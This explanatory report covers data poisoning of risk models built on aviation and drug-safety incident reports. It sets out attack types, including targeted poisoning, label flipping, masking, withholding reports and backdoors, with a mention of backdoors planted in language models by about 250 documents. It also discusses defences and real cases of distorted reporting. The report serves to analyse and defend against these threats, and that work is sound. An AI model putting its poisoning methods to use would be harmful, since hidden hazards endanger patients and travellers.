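# Data poisoning of risk models trained on incident reports: the threat and the defences

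## How incident reports become risk scores, and what poisoning means

An incident report is a record of an accident, a near miss, an adverse event or a hazard, sent to a body that collects such records. Pilots file them about confusing runway markings, nurses about delayed diagnoses, and patients about the side effects of a medicine. Aviation authorities, medicines regulators and hospitals have collected these reports for decades, and for most of that time people read them. There are now too many for people to read, so safety bodies increasingly use risk models, which are statistical or machine-learning models that turn incident reports into scores for hazards, products, organisations or events. Sorting by score gives a risk ranking, the order in which items come up for attention.

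Data poisoning means deliberately changing the data a model learns from in order to change its output. Risk models seem exposed to it because their data come from outside the organisation that runs them, sometimes from people or companies with a stake in the result. It is unclear how much this exposure matters. Researchers have poisoned many kinds of model in experiments, but apparently nobody has published such an experiment on a model trained on a safety-reporting database. The closest results come from models that predict data breaches and software exploits. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) summarises discussions among about 240 aviation professionals who met in Brussels in the summer of 2026. It treats AI as already part of occurrence analysis and mentions data poisoning once, in a list of things to monitor.

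### From a submission to a coded record

Suppose a pilot taxiing in the rain nearly turns onto a closed strip of pavement because the painted X that marks it as closed has faded. In the United States, the pilot can report this to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and any interested party may file. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Pilots also have a selfish reason to file, because the aviation regulator waives penalties for many inadvertent violations if the pilot reports within ten days.

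European aviation law requires reports of occurrences that pose a significant risk, and invites voluntary reports of anything else the reporter perceives as an actual or potential hazard (Poralla, 2026, *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting*). Medicines regulators set an even lower threshold. *Reporting suspected side effects* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) advises anyone who experiences a suspected side effect to report it, even if it is unclear whether the medicine caused it. A low threshold makes sense because a system that required proof first would learn of new hazards late. It also means that when a report arrives, the body receiving it usually cannot tell whether it is true.

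On March 11, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA said in its launch announcement that AEMS would replace seven separate databases, in which it had been processing about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, foods, tobacco products and veterinary products. Patients, consumers, clinicians and manufacturers all submit reports. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the launch did not change the submission requirements. Drug companies, for instance, still send individual case reports in a standard electronic format that the agency has accepted since January 2024.

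AEMS did change the timing of publication. The older databases released reports quarterly, and AEMS publishes them in real time. The quarterly cycle gave someone time, at least in principle, to notice a bad batch before outsiders downloaded it. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, noted that it was unclear how the FDA would assess the credibility of reports or verify their claims under the new system. The FDA aimed to have every product category in AEMS by the end of May, but in July its page on the system still described the consolidation as work in progress.

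Triage comes next, and ASRS offers the clearest public account of it. Staff date-stamp the pilot's report, and within five working days two analysts screen it, give it a first category and decide how much further work it needs. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes these analysts as experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. ASRS keeps a high-level category for every report it receives, but only the reports analysts select go on to detailed analysis and the public database. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear something up. Staff then remove everything that could identify the reporter, check the coding a final time and destroy the original report. This protects the reporter, but it also means nobody can later check the record against the original.

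If analysts think the faded X looks dangerous enough, they can send an alert directly to whoever can fix it, without involving a model. In 2023 ASRS sent such an alert about taxiway markings in Los Angeles. The airport replied that the area met standards, but that it would still enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

Most reports, however, have their effect in bulk, which requires someone to translate the narratives into codes from a fixed vocabulary. ASRS has its own taxonomy, and the FDA uses MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms. Many risk models receive only the codes, and coders have some latitude in choosing them. *Drug-specific safety signal prioritization of antibody-drug conjugates in breast cancer* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which one cancer drug has 252 reports under "platelet count decreased" and 225 under "thrombocytopenia",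 the medical name for a low platelet count. A model that counts single terms would count these as two middling signals, while a clinician would recognise one large signal.

Coding is also where AI has entered official aviation work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) received 18,000 reports in 2024, including follow-ups. In *AI and Data 4 Safety*, Powel told fellow safety specialists that reporting across EASA's member states had doubled in eight years while staffing had not. EASA receives each report, encodes it, allocates it to experts, updates it and stores it. For 2025, the agency planned to have AI models propose the mandatory coded fields, suggest changes when a follow-up arrives, and propose a score under the European Risk Classification Scheme. That scheme combines a severity score, based on the type of accident that could have resulted and the potential loss of life,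 with a probability score, based on the safety barriers involved.

Powel also asked who might change the version of events at each stage. An airline's safety department may edit the pilot's account, perhaps with its own AI tool, before the authority's staff and the authority's AI tool interpret it again. Powel worried that layers of automation might remove the unusual detail that matters. These stages also give several people a chance to alter a report deliberately.

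The last step in preparing a record is removing duplicates. If the first officer and a ground controller also report the faded X, ASRS analysts merge all three accounts into one record so that the event counts only once. Drug databases are too big for people to read this way. Tang and colleagues grouped 19,478,153 rows from the FDA's older drug database by case identifier and version number, which left 16,779,363 reports. This method catches a follow-up to a known case but does not, by itself, catch the same story filed as two new cases.

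### Labels, training and scores

The usual kind of model also needs a label on each record, the outcome or category it learns to predict. Labelling can take a lot of manual work. In *Applying machine learning and natural language processing to patient safety event reports*, Tabaie, Tran and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to find hospital reports that describe errors in diagnosing heart and vascular disease. They started with 12,466 reports and dropped 2,751 whose descriptions were empty or too short, then another 2,248 that they could not match to a patient record. One research associate read the remaining 7,467 and marked 1,249 as describing such an error, passing unclear cases to two clinicians. A second reader checked a random sample of 75 and disagreed with the first on two, both of which the first had marked as no error. The agreement was good, but about 99 percent of the labels rest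 on a single reading.

Labels can also come from the agencies that investigate the incidents. In *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models to Classify Aviation Safety Occurrences*, Siow (2025) took 475 published investigation reports from agencies in several countries and used each agency's own classification, "incident" or "serious incident", as the label. International rules require states to investigate serious incidents, but not incidents. The distinction is defined loosely enough that investigators within one agency disagree about it, and the classifications sometimes reflect policy as much as fact. In one of the cases Siow later used to test the model, the agency had upgraded the event from incident to serious incident to raise awareness of the safety issue.

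The model then learns patterns that connect a record's contents with its label. Siow described each event by 61 yes-or-no features, such as "landing phase", "runway excursion" or "tail strike", trained five types of model on a random 80 percent of the events and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times. The best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It classified 77 percent of the test events correctly, whereas always answering "incident" would have been correct for about 60 percent of them. Siow then retrained the chosen model on all 475 events and put it online as a web application where an investigator selects the features of a new occurrence and receives a prediction.

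Tang and colleagues split their data by date, which is closer to real use. They trained on 5,288 reports submitted through 2022 and tested on 8,241 submitted from 2023 onward, with a separate model for each of 11 kinds of harm. The models saw the drug, the patient's age group and sex, the region, the type of reporter, the number of other medicines and the time to onset. Results varied a good deal. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering, the models scored between 0.593 and 0.772. The top tenth of the ranked list for eye damage held 3.39 times as many relevant reports as a random tenth would. (The coded terms already show which reports mention eye damage, so a reviewer could just filter for them. The study makes more sense as a test of how far the surrounding details can carry a ranking.)

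| System | What it outputs | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Siow's classifier | "Incident" or "serious incident" for one aviation occurrence | Investigators deciding whether to open an investigation |
| EASA's tools, as Powel described them | Proposed codes and a proposed European risk score for one report | Data staff at EASA and national authorities, then the experts who receive the report |
| The model of Tang and colleagues | The likelihood that a drug report contains a given kind of harm | Drug-safety reviewers choosing what to read first; the authors rule out use for individual patients |
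| The model of Tabaie and colleagues | Whether a hospital report describes a cardiovascular diagnostic error | Hospital safety and quality staff |
| AEMS, run by the FDA | No published risk score; it gathers and displays the reports that others can model | FDA scientists looking for clusters of events, along with researchers and the public |

Tang's and Tabaie's models are research projects, and Siow worked independently of any agency, so the table mixes official practice with proposals. But official use is spreading, and US health officials have planned a tool for vaccine reports. Outsiders also use public databases to build models that the databases' operators never see. In *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety*, Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 studies and found that more than half used ASRS. In a May 2026 notice on *ASRS Database Online*, NASA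 asked people who run automated scripts on its downloads to identify themselves, because it was about to change the database's structure and wanted to know what that might break.

### What counts as poisoning

The standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), defines data poisoning as control over a subset of the training data through inserting or modifying samples. For incident reports, the definition needs to be slightly broader, because a company that withholds reports also changes what the model learns, and leaves no poisoned record to find.

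An attacker may want to make a model so bad at everything that people stop using it. NIST calls this availability poisoning. In an early example, a 2008 study of spam filters, attackers sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began blocking legitimate messages. Someone could do the same to a hazard model by filling reports of grave events with the vocabulary of routine ones until the model flagged everything. Such damage is usually easy to see because it lowers the accuracy figures that operators already watch.

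Targeted poisoning aims to change the output for one chosen item while leaving overall performance almost unchanged. For example, a manufacturer might want one infusion pump to look safe. NIST describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against. It also lists a variant well suited to incident data, in which the attacker targets every record that shares certain features, such as all reports about one device. This takes a small number of poisoned records, but the number grows with the size of the group, so attacking a rarely reported product takes fewer poisoned records than attacking a commonly reported one.

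Label flipping can serve either purpose. The attacker gives training records the wrong label, such as marking a "serious incident" as an "incident". Wrecking a whole model this way may take a large share of the data, while changing its output for a chosen item may take only several records if the attacker controls the labels. Reporters often don't control them, as when a pilot writes the narrative and an agency assigns the label. NIST uses the term "clean-label" for attacks that work under this limit. People who file drug reports have more control, because they fill in markers for hospitalisation or death that are very close to labels.

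In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses poisoned training data to make the model respond to a hidden trigger. In a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier worked normally on images without the patch, but gave the researchers' chosen answer on images with it. In incident reports, the trigger could be a phrase that always accompanies a low severity rating in the training data. Backdoors are demanding because the attacker has to influence the training data and also place the trigger in later inputs, but an airline or manufacturer that files reports regularly can do both.

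All of these differ from evasion, which manipulates the model's input after training and leaves the model itself unchanged. If an operator describes a runway excursion vaguely, so that the investigator using Siow's application never selects that feature, the application may wrongly classify the event as an "incident". The error affects only that event, and the application will treat the next one as before. A practical test for telling evasion from poisoning is whether the doctored report changes the score of any other report.

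In safety reporting, the same report can be both an input that the current model scores and training data for the next model. Powel said that EASA's models would be continuously retrained on user feedback, which is sensible because aircraft and procedures change. But it means that one false report can cause the current model to give a wrong score and then help train the next one. If a busy analyst accepts the wrong score, the feedback records that score as correct.

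### Why a ranking is a target of its own

In February 2026 ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Any body with so many reports has to choose which to act on, and a risk ranking determines much of that choice. Similarly, companies use exploit prediction scores to help decide which software flaws to patch first.

Suppose a regulator scores 1,000 products and investigates the ten with the highest scores. An attacker pushes one product from fifth place to eleventh. Six products move up one place each, and the other 993 stay put. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. Six of the 499,500 pairs have reversed, so tau is 1 − 12/499,500, or about 0.99998. That is almost perfect agreement, even though a product that was due for investigation will no longer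 get one.

To hide a dangerous product, the attacker only has to lower its score to just below that of the item at the cutoff, even if the score still indicates high risk. Where scores bunch together, the change needed may be tiny. Because items compete for places above the cutoff, the attacker can also leave the dangerous product's own records alone and raise the scores of others until they displace it. This second method doesn't work on Siow's classifier once it is trained, because each occurrence passes or fails on its own features.

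Poisoning that lowers a product's score is harder to catch than poisoning that raises it. If a harmless product rises into the top ten, an analyst will look at it, probably find little, and may begin to doubt the reports. That wastes time and can hurt the product's maker, but a dangerous product that drops out of the top ten gets no such check. Participants at the Brussels forum insisted that people must remain responsible for safety decisions, but an analyst can overrule a score only after seeing the case. A falsely low score can also perpetuate the error. Siow's training data consist entirely of events that some agency chose to investigate, so if the score keeps an occurrence from being investigated, the report that might have corrected the model is never written.

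## The main views on how serious the threat is

People who study these models disagree about how likely it is that someone could deliberately push a dangerous product down a ranking. Some argue that a handful of poisoned records is enough, so an attacker could use any open reporting channel. Others think real attackers control too little of the data for most attacks to be worth the trouble. Drug safety specialists mostly worry instead that honest reporting already distorts the data badly. The arguments about attackers come mainly from research on other kinds of model, such as image classifiers and language models, so part of the dispute is about how well those arguments apply to risk models.

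### A few records are enough

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, whatever the size of the dataset. They therefore reject the intuition that 250 false records would make no difference among a million honest ones. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

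If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records and not on their share of the database, a growing database offers no protection, and the threat depends on how many places records can be entered. Health care has hundreds of these, including clinics, laboratories and imaging centres. Abtahi and colleagues point out that a technician or data analyst can add records as a routine part of the job, without breaking into any system. An attacker needs only one entry point, so the defender has to secure them all. A public reporting system looks even more exposed, since an attacker can submit reports without working there.

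Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, based on experiments with models that make predictions from tables. A poisoned model, on this account, is not malfunctioning. It draws a sound inference from forged evidence, because it has no means of checking whether a label is true. A record that closely resembles the target can therefore outweigh a great many that don't. (Alparslan's attacker can overwrite existing entries and knows the target's details in advance, which is a good deal more than most people who file reports can do.)

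Abtahi and colleagues use repetition to explain why the absolute number of poisoned records matters, rather than their share of the data. A model passes over its training data several times, so 250 poisoned records seen three to five times give 750 to 1,250 exposures. But the honest records get the same number of passes, so repetition alone can't explain why dilution fails. A better explanation, at least for backdoors, is that the trigger appears in almost no honest records, so the honest data doesn't contradict what the model learns about it. This doesn't obviously extend to an infusion pump with hundreds of honest reports of serious failures, because those reports contradict the false ones. The claim about absolute numbers seems strongest for backdoors and for products that people rarely report.

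*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes "poison reports", false reports that the operators of a reporting platform take to be true. It supports the idea that open channels let false data in, but it warns of particular harm when such reports are numerous and varied, or when accepting one by mistake has very serious consequences.

Abtahi and colleagues also describe eight hypothetical attacks on health care AI. They rated their confidence in each one but gave none a "high" rating, which they reserved for scenarios with direct support from health care studies.

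| Hypothetical attack | Who plants the data | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A pneumonia detector misses cases in one demographic group | An insider with access to the hospital's image archive | Medium |
| A clinical language model favours certain medicines | An insider with access to the feedback used in training | Medium |
| A scheduling agent favours certain providers | An insider with system access | Medium |
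| A pathology model shared by many sites misclassifies rare cancers | One compromised institution | Medium |
| Fake patients put scripted histories into health records | A coordinated group | Low |
| A transplant system favours certain centres or groups | An insider at the allocation network | Low |
| A crisis triage system gives certain groups lower priority | An insider with access to past crisis records | Low |
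| A model bought from a vendor arrives already poisoned | A state, a competitor or an insider at the vendor | Medium |

The fake-patient scenario is the closest match to incident reporting. Over 12 to 18 months, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics and describe, for example, unusual heart symptoms that they attribute to stress. An AI scribe records what they say. The visits are real and the bills are accurate, so ordinary fraud checks find nothing, and the next model trained on the records would give such symptoms less weight. Detecting the scheme would require comparing records across patients, which many hospitals avoid for fear of breaking privacy law. The recruits would cost an estimated $20,000 to $200,000. False adverse event reports would presumably be much cheaper, since nobody would have to visit a clinic.

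The paper concludes that clinical AI will eventually be poisoned, but laboratory results and hypothetical attacks are limited evidence for such a strong claim. Its estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed, commonly 6 to 12 months, are based on expert judgement rather than measurement.

### Real attackers control too little

The main objection is that researchers assume attackers have more access to training data than is realistic. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, checked the assumptions of published attacks against a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Yet 72 percent of the practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data. *Multi-Faceted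 Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) raises the same objection to research on language models, arguing that developers clean and guard their data and that the assumption that attackers can access it is not sufficiently justified.

Attackers who gain access to the training data may still be unable to do much. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker by four things: knowledge of the features the model uses, knowledge of the algorithm that trains it, knowledge of the records it learns from, and leverage, meaning the part of the data the attacker can change. An attacker who lacks the knowledge has to practise on a substitute model, and the result may not carry over to the real one. Limited leverage means the attacker can change only some features of a record, and the unchanged features can cancel out the changed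 ones.

One of their targets was a model that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. Anyone can post misleading tweets about a flaw, but an attacker can't edit the public vulnerability databases that the model also reads, or stop other people from tweeting. Some incident data have similar protection. Siow's aviation classifier learned from published investigation reports, so an outsider would have to fool an investigation agency to get a false story into the data.

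Attackers may also lack a motive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and gives reasons to doubt that they pose much risk. Some would not have given a real attacker what they wanted. Academics carried out others, and it is unclear who else would have reason to. Someone with a product to protect may have simpler options that don't require guessing how a model works, such as disputing the regulator's findings.

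Together, these points suggest that most attacks on risk models would fail or require too many resources, but this is an inference, and the sources behind it are more cautious. Suciu and colleagues call their attack practical, even for attackers with limited leverage. Grosse and colleagues found that every type of attack they examined was relevant to some real systems. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) makes the most confident claim. It studies federated learning, where many devices or institutions train a shared model without pooling their data, and finds such systems highly robust in practice, even with simple defences that require few resources. However, it concentrates on untargeted attacks, which would be little use to a company that wants one product to look safe.

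The survey evidence is also weaker for safety bodies than for the average company, because safety bodies invite outsiders to contribute data, while most companies can keep them out. Grosse and colleagues note that, among practitioners who said their training data was closed to outsiders, about one in ten took more than three quarters of it from public sources, where someone could tamper with it before collection.

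Even a reliable average success rate would hide differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 900 combinations of a target image and a wrong answer, with eight attempts at each. A majority of the combinations worked every time, while about a sixth failed on most attempts. The easiest targets tended to be images on which the model's predictions had been unstable during ordinary training. The attacker in these tests knew the model and its data, so real attacks would probably succeed less often. In a risk ranking, however, the items most worth attacking are those just above the cutoff for investigation, and they may be among the easiest to move, so a low average success rate would not show that they are safe.

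### Honest reports already distort the data

Drug safety researchers usually look for possible side effects by measuring disproportionality, which is how much more often an event is reported with one product than with all others. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, use VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, to show how this can go wrong. None of the pitfalls they describe requires a false report. Someone has to recognise the event, suspect the medicine and decide to report it, and then someone has to choose a code, and each step skews what reaches the database. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* lists further problems, including under-reporting, duplicates and stimulated reporting, which is a rise in reports caused by publicity, litigation or a new rule rather than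 by more events. These databases also don't record how many people took a medicine without trouble.

Reports about one group of drugs can hide a possible hazard of another drug for years, even when nobody intends it. This effect is called masking. One measure of disproportionality compares the number of reports that mention both a drug and an event with an expected number, which is the number of reports on the drug multiplied by the share of all reports that mention the event. By 2003, VigiBase held 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, with the antidepressant venlafaxine. The expected number was 23, so there was no signal. It was that high because statins, a group of cholesterol medicines, had produced so many reports of rhabdomyolysis. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, they found 14 reports against an expected 6, which was a clear signal. With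 the statin reports included, the analysis showed no signal until 2010, about seven years later.

One can argue from examples like this that safety bodies should fix ordinary distortion first, because it affects every product every day, whereas an attack on a risk model built from these databases remains a possibility. Better duplicate detection and more careful comparisons would help even without an attacker. They would also make some attacks harder, since a crude campaign of false reports may look a lot like a batch of duplicates. This ranking is an inference from what drug-safety methodologists worry about. Fusaroli and colleagues argue for careful analysis but do not claim that attackers matter less.

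The obvious reply is that ordinary distortion is untargeted, whereas an attacker could choose which product to hide and when. Statins masked venlafaxine by accident, but an attacker might mask a drug deliberately by filing many reports of the same event with other drugs.

The two problems also overlap. Reports linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with autism jumped in 1999, after a fraudulent study, since retracted, claimed a connection. The people who filed those reports may all have been sincere. The fraud took place outside the database but changed what people reported to it, and a check for false submissions would not have caught that.

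### Remove, tolerate or control

People who take poisoning seriously still disagree about what to do. One approach is to detect bad records and remove them before training. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) argues that poisoning needs specialised countermeasures beyond ordinary security practice and tracking the data supply chain. As its title suggests, the hope is that an attack strong enough to work will also be detectable. Xu and colleagues are less optimistic about targeted attacks, which they say leave no trace in the data's overall distribution. They would rather work out in advance which items are easiest to attack and protect those. Filters can also remove genuine records. One that Suciu and colleagues tried on the exploit predictor caught the poisoned records but also marked many genuine warnings as suspicious.

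Robust training limits how far a few records can change a model, so the bad records don't have to be identified. Related work on certification tries to prove such a limit mathematically. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the model and its state at every step of training, and who in one version can replace up to a set number of records with anything. A guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones working within the same limit. People who believe a few records are enough for an attack will find that attractive, but those persuaded by the argument about leverage may think it takes too much effort to protect against an attacker they consider unrealistic.

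The remaining approach is to control who can write to the data and to keep provenance, a verifiable account of where each record came from and what was done to it. Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, a guide for developers by two Ericsson employees, say that poisoning is a greater risk where an organisation has little control over data collection, and advise accepting data only from verified members. Alparslan adds that a log of the records behind each prediction may deter attackers, because they would expect to be traced. This is sensible advice for a company database, but it is hard to apply to a system that is meant to take reports from any patient or pilot. NASA destroys original reports to protect reporters, which makes it harder to trace a record to its source.

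Abtahi and colleagues recommend combining these approaches. Their proposal centres on running several different models side by side and having people investigate where they disagree. They acknowledge that nobody has tested it in clinical use. Fusaroli and colleagues make the more modest suggestion that people use the statistics to support a decision rather than to make it. That also reduces what an attacker can gain, provided a person still looks at the case.

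### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. **Who has access?** Filing a false report is easy in many systems, but changing a label, editing someone else's report or withholding a whole series of reports usually takes a particular position. The case for worry depends on how many people with a motive hold one.
2. **How few records matter?** The evidence for a small, fixed number comes largely from backdoors. The number could be very different for a model that weighs false reports against honest ones about the same product.
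3. **Can anyone recognise tampering?** Isaac and Reno warn that checks for unusual shifts in the data may not separate an attack from natural change. If so, removing bad records is risky, and the case for the other defences gets stronger.
4. **What does each defence cost in missed hazards?** A new hazard often first appears as a few odd reports from people the safety body has never heard of. A filter may delete them, robust training may ignore them, and strict access control may keep them from arriving.

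## Who can change incident data, and how it has been distorted on purpose

A patient can add a report to a public database but can't edit anyone else's. A car maker can hold back reports about its own cars, and a hospital coder can change a report's category without changing the written account. All of them could distort a risk model, but in different ways, and some would need to know far more about the model than others. One way to compare them is the FAIL model from Suciu and colleagues, which describes attackers in terms of features, algorithms, instances (the records a model learns from) and leverage.

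### What an attacker can read and write

An attacker with little leverage can compensate by adding more records, but changing one feature this way often changes others. Suciu and colleagues point out that someone who posts tweets to alter the words that appear alongside a software flaw also alters the number of tweets about it. Similarly, a manufacturer that files twenty reports of trivial faults to make its infusion pump look harmless also adds twenty to the pump's total, which may raise its risk score if the model treats a large number of reports as a warning.

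Public databases give attackers a good deal of instance knowledge. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs jointly with the FDA, lets anyone download its reports. However, CDC's *About The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that the public files contain only what people first submitted. Government analysts use a version with medical records and later corrections. An attacker who rehearses on the public files is therefore practising on different data from the government's, and may find weaknesses that an official model doesn't have. (Outsiders who build models from the public files have no such protection.)

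Security companies often keep some of their models' features secret for this reason. A safety body could publish the reports but keep some features secret too, such as a measure of how reliable each reporter has been.

The FAIL model doesn't fit incident reporting perfectly. Suciu and colleagues assume that someone other than the attacker assigns the labels, as when a malware author submits a program and an antivirus company's engineers decide whether it is malicious. That assumption fits an attacker who is a member of the public, but organisations often rate the severity of their own accidents, and coders assign labels as their job. The paper's definition of leverage also covers only changes to a record's features, so it leaves out withholding a report, which can be a very efficient attack.

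A crude model might score products by the share of their reports that are serious. A product with 40 reports, 10 of them serious, would score 25 percent. If the manufacturer withholds five serious reports, the share falls to 5 in 35, or about 14 percent. If a coder instead marks five serious reports as minor, it falls to 5 in 40, or 12.5 percent. An outsider who can only add reports would have to file 30 false ones about minor problems to match the manufacturer's 14 percent.

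| Actor | What they know | What they can change | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of the public | Whatever the database publishes | The content of their own reports, but usually not the final codes | Raise the risk score of someone else's product |
| An organisation that must report on itself | Its own events in full, and usually the reporting rules | Whether, when and how it reports an event, often including the severity | Lower its own score |
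| An insider who codes or labels reports | The records, the coding rules and perhaps the model | Codes, labels and decisions about duplicates | Either |
| Someone who compromises an upstream data feed | Whatever passes through the feed | Any field in those records, and whether they arrive | Either |

### Members of the public

People might file false reports to help a lawsuit, punish a company or support a campaign. A company could also pose as a member of the public to damage a rival. Suciu and colleagues describe a developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The developer can't alter the competitor's app to fool the detector (an evasion attack), but can try to poison the detector's training data.

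Outsiders can usually raise a risk score more easily than they can lower one. They can't remove genuine reports, and diluting them takes many false ones. They could try to mask a hazard by reporting the same event for other products, but that also takes many reports if the database is large.

VAERS accepts reports from anyone. CDC warns that officials may review reports that look fabricated before adding them to the database, and that knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime, punishable by a fine and imprisonment. These measures probably deter some people and catch clumsy fabrications, but officials have no reason to review a false report that looks plausible.

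In the best-known hoax, James Laidler, an American doctor, tested the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in the mid-2000s by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. By Laidler's account, the system accepted the report, and someone from VAERS later called to ask for permission to delete it. This one old anecdote can't show how many fabrications get in today, but it suggests that human follow-up, rather than a check at entry, caught the report.

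However, VAERS follows up selectively, asking for more information, such as health records, when a report counts as serious. An attacker therefore has to choose between claiming a serious injury, which may influence a model more but prompts these requests, and a minor one, which will probably attract no attention.

An attacker may be able to distort the data without inventing an event, by getting several people to report the same real one. Since May 2025 the public VAERS files have also included secondary reports, meaning the first report from each additional source about the same patient, vaccine and dose. If a parent and a doctor both report one child's fever, the public data can now contain two records of it. CDC says clearly that secondary reports are not additional events, but an outsider who builds a model carelessly could count them as such.

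Attackers can also now see their results sooner. People still file vaccine reports through VAERS, although CIDRAP reported that AEMS, the FDA's new combined database, had replaced it. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) explains that the VAERS website, reporting infrastructure and requirements have not changed. AEMS displays the VAERS data on a dashboard that refreshes daily, so someone who files a distinctive false report may be able to check soon afterwards whether it was added. The dashboard also separates reports that came directly from the public from those that came through manufacturers, which could help defenders, since a sudden rise in only one channel would be easy to see.

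A small number of reports can have a large effect. In July 1999, CDC recommended postponing further doses of RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, after VAERS received reports of 15 infants with a bowel obstruction. The physician Jake Scott recounts the case in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and RotaShield left the market. Fifteen convincing fake reports might have caused the same pause, but those studies would presumably have exposed them.

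### Organisations that report on themselves

Airlines, drug companies, car makers and railways all have to report some of their own failures. When they distort those reports, they usually do it to look safer, so they can avoid a recall, keep a contract or stay out of court. Greater openness can strengthen that motive. Morgan Lewis expects AEMS to make it easier for plaintiffs' lawyers and advocacy groups to compare products and question manufacturers. That would be good for accountability, but it would also make each honest report more damaging to the company that files it.

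These organisations need to know almost nothing about the model, whereas most published attacks require more knowledge of it. Almost any sensible risk model will give a lower risk score to a company with fewer serious reports, so a company that withholds them doesn't need to know the features or the algorithm, or practise on a substitute model. The argument that real attackers know too little is therefore much weaker here.

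In January 2015 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), announced that Honda would pay $70 million in penalties. Over about 11 years, Honda had failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury, along with certain warranty claims. US law requires car makers to submit this information so that NHTSA can spot defects early. The case shows that a large company can leave a big gap in a safety database for more than a decade. Honda blamed data-entry and programming errors, so the case doesn't prove deliberate distortion.

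Intent is clearer in the Cruise case. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA.

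Cruise did report the crash, so a count of crashes would have been correct, as would a model that used only the date, place and vehicle. But the report omitted that the robotaxi moved off with the pedestrian underneath it. This was the part of the event that showed most about the robotaxi's own behaviour, since a human driver had caused the initial collision. A model trained on such reports would learn about the pedestrian collision but not what the robotaxi did afterwards. This kind of omission is hard to find because the record looks complete.

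Many people distorted the injury records on Britain's railway. In 2011 RSSB, the industry's safety body, estimated that 500 to 600 reportable injuries had gone unreported over five years at Network Rail, which runs the track, and its contractors. RSSB linked this to pressure on workers and contractors to keep accident figures low. An injured worker who fears losing shifts or a supervisor who wants to meet a target can keep an injury out of the records without any central plan.

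Risk rankings could make such pressure worse. A model trained on incident reports may give a contractor that reports every injury a higher risk score than one that hides half of them. If a regulator inspects the contractors with the highest scores, the honest contractor would get more inspections, and contractors would have another reason to hide injuries.

Organisations may sometimes want to raise a rival's risk score instead, but their official reporting channel rarely lets them do this because it mostly covers their own products. However, an airline that reports a faulty engine part, for example, also affects the risk score of the part's manufacturer, and may have a reason to blame the part rather than its own maintenance.

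### Insiders who code and label reports

A coder or analyst can do things that the attacker in the FAIL paper can't. Suciu and colleagues note that the simplest way to make a model give a wrong answer about a chosen item would be to put that item in the training data with the wrong label. They dismiss this as impractical because their attacker doesn't control the labels, but an insider who codes reports about an infusion pump can give those reports the wrong labels.

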